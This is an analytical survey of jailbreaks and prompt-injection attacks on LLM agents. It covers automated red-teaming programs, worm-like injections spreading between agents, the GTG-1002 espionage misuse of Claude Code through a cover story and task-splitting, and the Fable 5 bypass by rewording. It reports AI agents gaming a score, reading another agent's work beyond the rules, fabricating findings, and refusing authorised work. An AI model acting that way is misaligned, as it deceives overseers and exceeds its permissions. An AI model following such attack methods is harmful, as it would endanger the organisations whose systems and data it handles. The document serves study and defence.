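In all five models, activation also tended to be lower in runs with unsafe calls. In a random pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run has the lower activation 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model (this figure is called the AUC, and guessing would give 50%). An operator who can read the model's activations could therefore use low activation as a warning, though it would miss some unsafe calls and raise some false alarms.

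A warning sign needn't be a cause. To test that, Gupta and colleagues reset the activation during tool use to its level in the matching chat request, where it was usually higher. If the drop were the whole problem, the unsafe calls should have disappeared. In four of the five models most of them didn't:

| Model | Unsafe calls that stopped | Model called a tool safely instead | Model called no tool |
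|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Command R7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |

When the intervention worked, it mostly stopped the model from using tools. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. Almost all of Gemma's 90% also came from calling no tool, and Gemma made few unsafe calls to begin with, so its result is not an exception.

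Pushing harder along the direction had much the same effect. In Mistral and Llama, a push strong enough to remove nearly all the unsafe calls also removed 87–90% of the calls on harmless requests. In Mistral, a gentler push cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. Gupta and colleagues found no setting that removed nearly all the unsafe calls and left the agent useful. The direction seems to affect whether a model calls tools much more than which calls it makes.

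It's also doubtful that Gupta and colleagues found a true refusal direction in every model. Removing Arditi and colleagues' direction largely stopped refusals. When Gupta and colleagues removed theirs, refusals fell in Command R7B, Mistral and (slightly) Llama, but rose in Gemma and in Qwen, where they went from 78% to 94%. Their direction was built from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it might reflect how harmful a request seems, which Yong and Bach treated as separate from how inclined a model is to comply. Gupta and colleagues checked their direction against one built from refused and accepted requests, and the two were fairly similar. Still, the drop they measured in four models during tool use is better evidence that something safety-related weakens than that refusal itself does.

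### When the jailbreak is still in the conversation

A jailbreak stays in an agent's conversation while the agent works, so an operator might want to interrupt with a safety reminder before the agent does anything irreversible. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*. They gave eight open models 192 workplace tasks, each containing legitimate work and an opportunity to take one unauthorised action. They paused the agent before that action and continued from exactly the same point twice, once with a neutral message to review the remaining work and once with a message that also told it to consider safety and permissions.

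They call a pair "persistent unsafe" if the agent took the unauthorised action after both messages. This happened in 85.7% of pairs with Qwen3-14B, which was also the worst model in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but in only 1.0% with the newer Qwen3.6-27B. The other six models ranged from 3.2% to 28.9%. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the reminder worked, because the rate is also low when the agent behaves well after the neutral message.

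Size clearly isn't what separates these models. Qwen3.5-9B, with fewer parameters than Qwen3-14B, had a rate of 28.9%.

The safety reminder helped Gemma-3-12B the most: in 19.3% of pairs, the model finished the legitimate work safely after the reminder, having failed to finish it properly after the neutral message. However, on a matching set of tasks where every action was authorised, Mistral-Small-24B completed the work after the neutral message but not after the reminder in 13.1% of pairs. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of overcaution, to a greater degree, in GPT-5.5.

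The rates above can't show whether the jailbreak causes the persistence, as the paper's title suggests it does, because they combine runs with the jailbreak in the conversation and runs with a harmless text in its place. Wang and colleagues ran every task both ways. Even if Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action in every pair with the jailbreak, it must also have taken it in about 71% of the pairs without one to reach 85.7% overall, so most of its unsafe behaviour didn't need a jailbreak.

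The experiment also stays within a single task, so it doesn't show whether a jailbreak in one task affects the same agent's next task, which would matter for agents that keep a memory between tasks. The "cross-task predictability" in the paper's subtitle refers to using a model's internal activity to predict how the reminder would turn out on tasks the predictor hadn't seen. This worked moderately well for some models.

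## What changes when the attacker, the target or both are agents?

Tools help an attacker find attacks, and they make a successful attack on a target more damaging. An attacker with tools can run many trials, read the target's actions as feedback, keep notes, and rewrite the program that runs its search. A target with tools has credentials, keeps information between sessions, and reads text written by people and other agents.

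### Attackers that improve their own methods

People designed the PAIR loop, and the attacker model only wrote the prompts. In several 2026 projects, a model also did much of the design work.

In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write whole red-teaming programs. GPT-5 started with two existing programs and their success rates. In each generation it wrote several new programs. The software tested them on a small set of harmful requests and added the best one to the collection that GPT-5 would read in the next generation. A smaller attacker model, not GPT-5, wrote the jailbreaks by running GPT-5's program.

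| Attacker | Target | Best program by GPT-5 | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Llama 2 7B | 96% | 60% |
| Mixtral | Llama 3 8B | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 83% |

The last row is a self-attack. When Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attack itself with a much simpler method, it succeeded on two of 50 requests by their stricter judge. The two studies used different requests and judges but the same model, so the program around an attacker seems to matter a great deal. Yuan and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B as the attacker to match the target's ability, and their result doesn't show that it has a special advantage against itself.

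The success rates are probably a little high, because the judge that scored the results also guided the search, so a program could improve its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had five people check 200 replies. They found that about 9% of the replies the judge counted as successes were not, which is too few to explain the gap between GPT-5's programs and most of their rivals.

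GPT-5's programs also worked unchanged on closed models. They succeeded on 100% of requests with GPT-5.1, 88% with GPT-5.2, 60% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48% with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 95.5%, 75.5%, 67.9% and 47.5% for X-Teaming, a human-designed attack. X-Teaming's figures come from another paper, so small differences don't mean much, but GPT-5 seems to have roughly matched the best human design. GPT-5 still needed human work to start from. When Yuan and colleagues removed the better of the two starting programs, it made no progress after the second generation.

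The coding agents in *Claudini* (2026) improved a different kind of attack, the search for character strings, which began with GCG. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 published algorithms with their scores, a computing cluster and a script for testing new algorithms on a fixed budget. In each of about 100 rounds, Claude wrote a new algorithm, ran it and read the result.

One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open OpenAI model that works as a safety classifier. Claude's best algorithm got 80% of 40 harmful requests past it, compared with 47.5% for the best published one. The other was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. Algorithms that the agents had developed on other models succeeded against it every time, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after tuning. (The injection only had to make the model output one harmless word, which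 is a much easier goal than getting an agent to do something damaging.)

These algorithms need access to the target's weights, so nobody can run them directly on a closed model. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas, and Claude did far worse when given only the original GCG.

Giving attackers this much freedom also caused some problems for the researchers. Late in one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to game its score, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed. In another, a GPT-5.5 agent found that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

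### Learning why an attack works

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 to attack other agents that edit files and run commands. The targets used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex software but ran on models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, so no model attacked its own family.

The attacker works like this:

1. It writes down why it expects the target to fail and what evidence would prove it wrong.
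2. It designs an attack to test that explanation and runs it on the target in a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment where nothing real can break.
3. It reads the full record of the target's messages, tool calls and results, and decides whether the explanation held up.
4. It keeps the explanation if at least three tests have confirmed it, at least one of those attacks succeeded, and its confidence is 0.6 or more.

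Confidence here has a simple definition, which ignores inconclusive tests:

confidence = (confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + refutations + 2)

Three confirmations and one refutation give 4/6, or 0.67, so the attacker keeps the explanation. A second refutation would lower this to 4/7, or 0.57, and the attacker would need more evidence.

Mao and colleagues then froze the collection and gave the attacker one attempt at each new case, with no feedback. It succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival search method. The single attempt makes this a demanding test compared with PAIR, which uses 90 queries per request.

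The 14-point lead somewhat overstates the method's advantage, though. Replaying the benchmarks' published attacks succeeded about 37% of the time, averaged the same way, which beats every rival search method. The rivals also developed their attacks with a weaker model, Qwen3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues ran their method with that model against DeepSeek, its success rate on one of the three benchmarks fell from 86% to 70%, level with the best rival, though it still led on the other two. Some of the original advantage evidently came from a more capable attacker, as the capability-gap account would predict.

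Explanations learned on one target also worked on others. On average, they were 88% as successful as explanations learned on the target itself, even though the three models come from different companies. An attacker evidently doesn't need to practise on a model closely related to the target. The most common weakness, found in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, software and benchmark, was that agents accepted a claim of authority without checking it.

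The same explanations can guide repairs. Mao and colleagues wrote fixes for the conditions that the attacks relied on, such as a missing authorisation check, and the attacks' average success rate on one benchmark fell from 76% to 35%. They measured this by replaying existing attacks, so an attacker that adapted to the fixes might do better.

### Tools can also get in the attacker's way

Giving the target tools doesn't always make it easier to jailbreak. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) had an agent running on DeepSeek V3.2 carry out three existing conversational attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 200 HarmBench requests, first with text only and then with simulated tools for the target.

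| Attack | Text only | Target has tools | Requests gained | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

The last two columns give the number of requests on which only one version of the attack worked. These counts are much stronger evidence for the two falls than for the rise. Chance could easily produce ActorAttack's split of 42 gains and 32 losses.

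Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls fill the conversation with technical output and interrupt attacks that steer it gradually. ActorAttack plans its roles at the start, so it may be less affected. Dou and Yang didn't test this explanation, and tools may also confuse a small model.

These results are consistent with the evidence that models will use tools to take actions that they refuse to discuss in chat. HarmBench consists mostly of requests for text, and tools do little to help a model write a forbidden answer. But the tests in which tools made models less safe used tasks that the tools could carry out. Dou and Yang's results still suggest that a text-only success rate poorly predicts how well the same attack will work against an agent.

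The study also found that using an agent helped the attacker. X-Teaming's success rate was 65% in its original form and 76% when the agent ran it. The agent could delete a failed attempt from the conversation before the target saw the next message. Of the 47 requests on which only the agent's version worked, 36 involved at least one deletion. Failed attempts seem to make a target more likely to refuse later messages, so an attacker that can erase them has an advantage that a person typing into an ordinary chat window may not have.

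### A support agent with access to mail and orders

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers. One version can only chat, while another can also read and send mail, look up orders, issue refunds and leave notes on a customer's record. An attacker finds a message that jailbreaks both versions equally well.

| The attacker wants | From the chatbot | From the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A refund they aren't owed | A promise that staff may refuse to honour | The money |
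| Another customer's address | A guess, unless the address is in the conversation | The real address, if the agent can open that order |
| A fraudulent email | A draft that the attacker must send | An email from the shop's own account |
| Lasting influence | Nothing once the conversation ends | A note that the agent may read and follow next time |

The agent is also open to more attackers. Only someone using the chatbot can jailbreak it, but anyone who can email the shop can try a prompt injection on the agent. The request may also look harmless, because issuing refunds is part of the agent's job. The agent has to detect that this particular customer isn't entitled to one.

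Repeated success is worth more against the agent too. A second copy of a forbidden answer is worth nothing to someone who already has the first, whereas a second refund is worth as much as the first. If each message works with probability p, independently of the others, and the attacker sends N of them, then

expected number of refunds = N × p

If each message has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages to a chatbot will almost certainly get the forbidden answer, and will gain nothing by sending more. Against an agent that can issue refunds, 1,000 messages would produce ten refunds on average, and 10,000 would produce 100, unless something other than the model stopped them. A success rate that seems low enough for a chatbot may therefore be too high for an agent that handles money.

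Real success rates can be much higher than 1%. One of the benchmarks that Mao and colleagues used plants instructions in the material that agents read while shopping, working with code or doing everyday tasks. With a single attempt per case, their attacker succeeded between 9% and 41% of the time, depending on the model and the software. The environments were simulated and the tasks weren't limited to customer service, so these figures are only a rough guide to what would happen to the shop. (OpenAI's attacker model GPT-Red has been used on a live vending agent, which is a closer match.)

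### When copies of a model exchange messages

An agent that reads and sends messages can also spread an attack to other agents. If it follows an injected instruction to copy that instruction into its own messages, the next agent that reads one may do the same. A system made of several copies of one model looks particularly exposed, because a message that manipulates one copy has a good chance of working on another.

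Researchers had shown by 2024 that attacks could spread this way. The Morris II experiments, summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), used email assistants and 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In an updated version, an instruction passed through a chain of 20 steps. Its success rate at both copying itself and doing its damage stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experiments assumed that the assistants automatically stored incoming mail, retrieved it later and used it to write new messages. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) found that instructions could also spread among cooperating agents that didn't share all their messages.

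*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) moved from purpose-built assistants to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that has more than 40,000 active installations. The tests ran on an isolated network with five models. The attack could arrive through a web page, an add-on or a direct message. To succeed, it had to get the agent to copy the attack text into a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, run the payload and spread the attack to other agents. Across 2,250 trials, 63% of attacks succeeded, and the add-on route worked best, at 82%. The attack could spread for up to five steps, but it tended to weaken as each agent reworded the text.

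The attacker in these tests needed no special access beyond what an ordinary participant in a shared channel has. OpenClaw's default settings did much of the rest:

- The model receives messages from strangers in the same stream of text as its owner's instructions.
- OpenClaw loads its settings files without checking who changed them.
- The agent can run commands without anyone else's approval.
- Add-ons run with all the agent's permissions.

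OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that the controls that would break the cycle were turned off in every public configuration they examined. So the 63% reflects default permissions at least as much as the models. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a six-agent system, where adding four defences to the design cut injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%.

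### Which agents pass an attack on?

An attack can also spread by persuading agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a cause to promote by private message. They counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the cause by the end.

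Whale welfare, a harmless cause, spread among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. AI supremacy spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach the others only through a go-between, few agents adopted either kind of cause.

A second experiment tested longer chains, in which agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings. The researchers used a language model to refine messages meant to make an agent take an action, such as running an unknown script, and then pass the message on. If each infected agent converts a share p of the agents it meets, the infection grows when each one meets more than 1/p others. Agents that had copied the message into the file that loads at the start of each session converted 55% of the agents they met, so two meetings each would be enough.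 Agents that had saved it elsewhere converted 17% and would need six.

Model family didn't predict which models were vulnerable. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed most of these messages on Claude Haiku 4.5. The messages usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same family as Haiku, was immune. It refused even when the researchers put the message in its own settings file, and warned the other agent instead.

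The spread was also easy to stop in these tests. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop new messages to get around it. Agents with work to do were less likely to spread an infection, mostly because they lost track of it while working. The same methods of spreading messages failed on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, except when a script installed the message directly. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

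Using different models in one system might seem an obvious precaution, and Papadopoulos and colleagues expect ideas to spread less easily in a more varied population. But variety has a cost. Suppose that a message has a 30% chance of manipulating any given model, and that it reaches all five agents in a team:

| Team | Chance that all five fail | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies that always react alike | 30% | 30% |
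| Five models that react independently | 0.2% | 83% |

Real teams fall somewhere in between, since copies don't always react alike and different companies' models share some weaknesses. But the example shows why *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) calls mixed teams neither categorically unsafe nor categorically beneficial. Mixing models makes an attacker much less likely to compromise the whole team but more likely to compromise at least one agent. If any one of the five agents can issue refunds or send mail on its own, the second risk may matter more.

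## What have real cases shown, and how is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

In two well-known cases, people got past a model's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate. Spies told Anthropic's coding agent that it was helping with security tests, and researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to repair code that it had refused to inspect for security flaws. Neither case clearly involved a model writing a jailbreak for another copy of itself. The second case led the US government to restrict a commercial model, and developers have since been trying to agree on a scale for jailbreak severity.

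### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them.

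To get past Claude's safety training, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether stolen credentials worked. It gave these jobs to separate copies of Claude without revealing the larger plan.

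This is a hard case for refusal training because a model that evaluates one request at a time has little reason to refuse if a real security tester might make each of those requests. The length of the attack eventually exposed the group, and that is easier to notice across an account than within one conversation.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. At its busiest, Claude carried out several operations a second.

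Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, so it's closer to Claude's share of the activity than its share of the skill. People chose the targets, built the software that ran the campaign, and decided when to break in, when to use stolen credentials and what to take. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools for security testing, not on new malware. Claude seems mainly to have replaced the labour of a team of operators.

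Claude wasn't a very reliable replacement. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the group had to check its results carefully. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although later models may make such mistakes less often.

The account also calls for caution because all of it comes from Anthropic. The company named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that would help outside investigators look for the same intruders or check who they were. Anthropic also suggests the case probably reflects how attackers use frontier models in general. That may well be right, but the company can only see how people use Claude.

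### Claude directing Claude

The GTG-1002 campaign came close to an attack by one agent on others of the same model family. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude to split each cyberattack into tasks for other copies of Claude, which carried them out without the wider context. One copy therefore passed on requests that the others might have refused if they had known their purpose.

This case still differs from the self-attacks in Kritz and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic attributes the cover story and the carefully written prompts to the human operators, and doesn't describe the coordinating copy of Claude testing different wordings to see which ones the others would accept. Some of the coordination also came from the automated system around Claude, so it's unclear how much of the deception passed from one copy to another. The method also doesn't require the models to be from the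 same family, because a model from any developer might do a job that looks harmless.

To document a real attack within a family, you'd need records of one agent's messages defeating the safeguards of another agent that runs on a related model. The public account of GTG-1002 doesn't include any. The self-spreading attacks that Zhang and colleagues built for OpenClaw agents ran only on an isolated network. (Claude agents did attack real organisations during tests in 2026, but these weren't jailbreaks by users: as SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* explains, misconfigured evaluations had given the agents internet access.)

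### What more ordinary misuse looks like

One state-sponsored campaign can't show what is typical. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% used AI to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already broken into, as GTG-1002 did.

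The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers could be becoming more dangerous, or Anthropic could be getting better at detecting serious ones, because the sample contains only people whom it caught and whose methods it could study in detail. Some of these people may also have asked for things that Claude never refused, so not every case is necessarily a jailbreak.

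The sample is more useful for showing how hard it has become to judge an attacker. Security teams have traditionally treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of skill, but in Anthropic's data the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap was presumably this small because the model supplied much of the knowledge. The more dangerous attackers stood out by using AI for the demanding later stages of an attack. Jailbreaks are similarly hard to judge, since a crude method may help an attacker much more than a clever or surprising one.

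### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a related model with weaker safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals inside and outside the country from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped working, just before 10 pm. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time a government's intervention had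 led to the suspension of general access to a model.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said the government's letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described the problem only verbally.

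Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Willison quotes, described the Amazon test in more detail. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her assessment, and she said the company wasn't paying her. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

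On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became generally available again the next day.

### Bug fixing or a bypass?

Moussouris argues that the researchers didn't bypass anything. People who defend software need a model to find a flaw, fix it and write a test that confirms the fix, and she thinks developers can't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code. Anthropic made a similar argument. Its first statement called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that unlocks something specific rather than a wide range of harmful behaviour. It later classed the finding as minor.

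Anthropic also ran tests, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that's right, a malicious user gained little from getting Fable 5 to do it.

The government's case was stronger than the phrase "bug fixing" makes it sound, though. A script that tests a repair may have to trigger the original flaw, which can also make it a working demonstration of an attack. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic listed exploit development among the activities it expects the model's safeguards to block. The episode also looks quite like a jailbreak by Wei and colleagues' definition, since rewording the request got much of the help that Fable 5 had just refused.

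Officials also had reason to worry about what else the same wording might unlock. Anthropic had described the underlying model as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 on known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. Anthropic is right that the report revealed no capability unique to Mythos, but the test seems to have been too easy to reveal one, and the results don't show whether Fable 5 would have found much harder flaws in harder code.

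Even so, the suspension looks disproportionate. It took a model away from everyone, including the defenders who used it, because of a finding that the government hadn't explained in detail. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard now in use is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. The dispute may not have been wholly technical. Willison discusses an Axios report in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be a change of attitude on Anthropic's part.

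### What changed when Fable 5 came back

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report and says it stops the specific technique more than 99% of the time. According to the company, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also reports user complaints that Fable 5 now refuses basic biology questions. The security benefit is probably small, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. The benefit may be larger if the classifier also blocks similarly worded requests to find harder flaws, but a 99% success rate against one known technique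 doesn't show that it does.

Some independent evidence suggests that Fable 5's safeguards are strong. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, measured the cost of jailbreaking four models reliably enough to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published four weeks after Fable 5's return, it reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, but the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests.

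### The disputed multi-agent claim

A separate claim about Fable 5 is more relevant to models attacking models. Soon after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator said he had used several agents to bypass its safeguards and had obtained harmful material on cybersecurity and chemistry. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic denied that the examples he posted proved a real jailbreak of its core safety systems.

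Pliny also published what he described as Fable 5's system prompt, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed that it is authentic. Even an authentic prompt would be poor evidence for the larger claim, because getting a model to reveal its instructions is much easier than getting it to help with an attack. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to prevent its models from revealing them.

To settle the dispute, other researchers would need to reproduce the method and check whether the answers went beyond what Opus 4.8 or another available model would give. If the agents ran on Claude, the researchers would also need to find out what the agents contributed, because a person can use several agents just to divide up a request, as GTG-1002 did. That wouldn't show that one Claude model had worked out how to jailbreak another. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against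 Claude Fable 5* notes that claims, denials and partial disclosures like these have become a predictable part of model launches.

### Anthropic's severity scale

During the suspension, there was no accepted way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Software security has for years had CVSS, a standard system for scoring vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar system, because nobody will ever eliminate them completely and organisations need to know which ones to deal with first.

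At the beginning of July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
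|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turning the method into an attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success within a try or two |
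| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse. Capability gain is about expertise in cyberattacks, and ease of weaponization is about expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak might produce something that even an expert attacker would value, but reproducing it might require great skill in prompting.

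The calculation begins with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring stops:

capability gain = 0 → CJS-0

capability gain > 0 → add the four scores and look up the level for the total

A jailbreak could therefore be public, easy to use and effective on many tasks, and still rate CJS-0 if it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a database attack that appears in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

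Reviewers can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because developers have no quick fix or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the scale works over time. Log4Shell is a serious vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. It became public in December 2021.

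Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and it had found Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large, so the other three axes would have counted too. If the method worked only on this one vulnerability, its breadth score would have been zero. Reviewers could still have raised the final level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as one reason to do so.

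Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. Unlike in the first case, the attacker learns nothing that they couldn't have learned more easily from another source.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right. This assumes that reviewers score what the researchers got from the model. The rating might be different if they scored what the method could have got with harder code, but nobody has published the evidence needed to tell. Log4Shell is easier to rate because the example specifies exactly what the model found.

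A moving baseline also means that a jailbreak can be rated less severe even as attackers as a whole become more capable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes tests of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI that anyone can download. It wrote a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos. Anthropic also altered a copy so that its refusal rate fell to 6%. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, and this was only one kind of task, but if the comparison is fair, an attacker now has less to gain from jailbreaking a Mythos-class model to write exploits. Such a jailbreak would therefore rate as less severe on Anthropic's scale.

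Weak safeguards at one company could lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at another in the same way. If anyone can jailbreak a rival model for $300, reviewers might count that model's capabilities as already available. That makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be a bad way to decide how strong a developer's safeguards should be, because each company could point to the others' failures.

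Not every scoring system works like this. A formula from the security vendor 0DIN, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, doesn't include a comparison with existing tools. If V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models affected, R the share of subject areas in which the method works and F the average fidelity of the answers, then

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

A jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula gives more weight to working across vendors than across one vendor's models, so an attack that works only within one family scores lower. The score measures how widely a method works, which is useful for comparing jailbreaks, but a high score doesn't mean the answers would help an attacker much.

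### An industry version, and who gets to decide

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though the outlet couldn't confirm whether Anthropic helped write it. The Forum's framework has almost the same four components as the draft, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

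Capability gain is again the most important component, and its baseline changes as models and tools improve. A 3 for capability gain means that the jailbroken model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. A jailbreak gets a 3 for scope if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of attack. The Forum also warns that a jailbreak that scores zero can still do harm, and that the developer should deal with it through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

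The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. In late November, Anthropic still described its own scale as an early draft.

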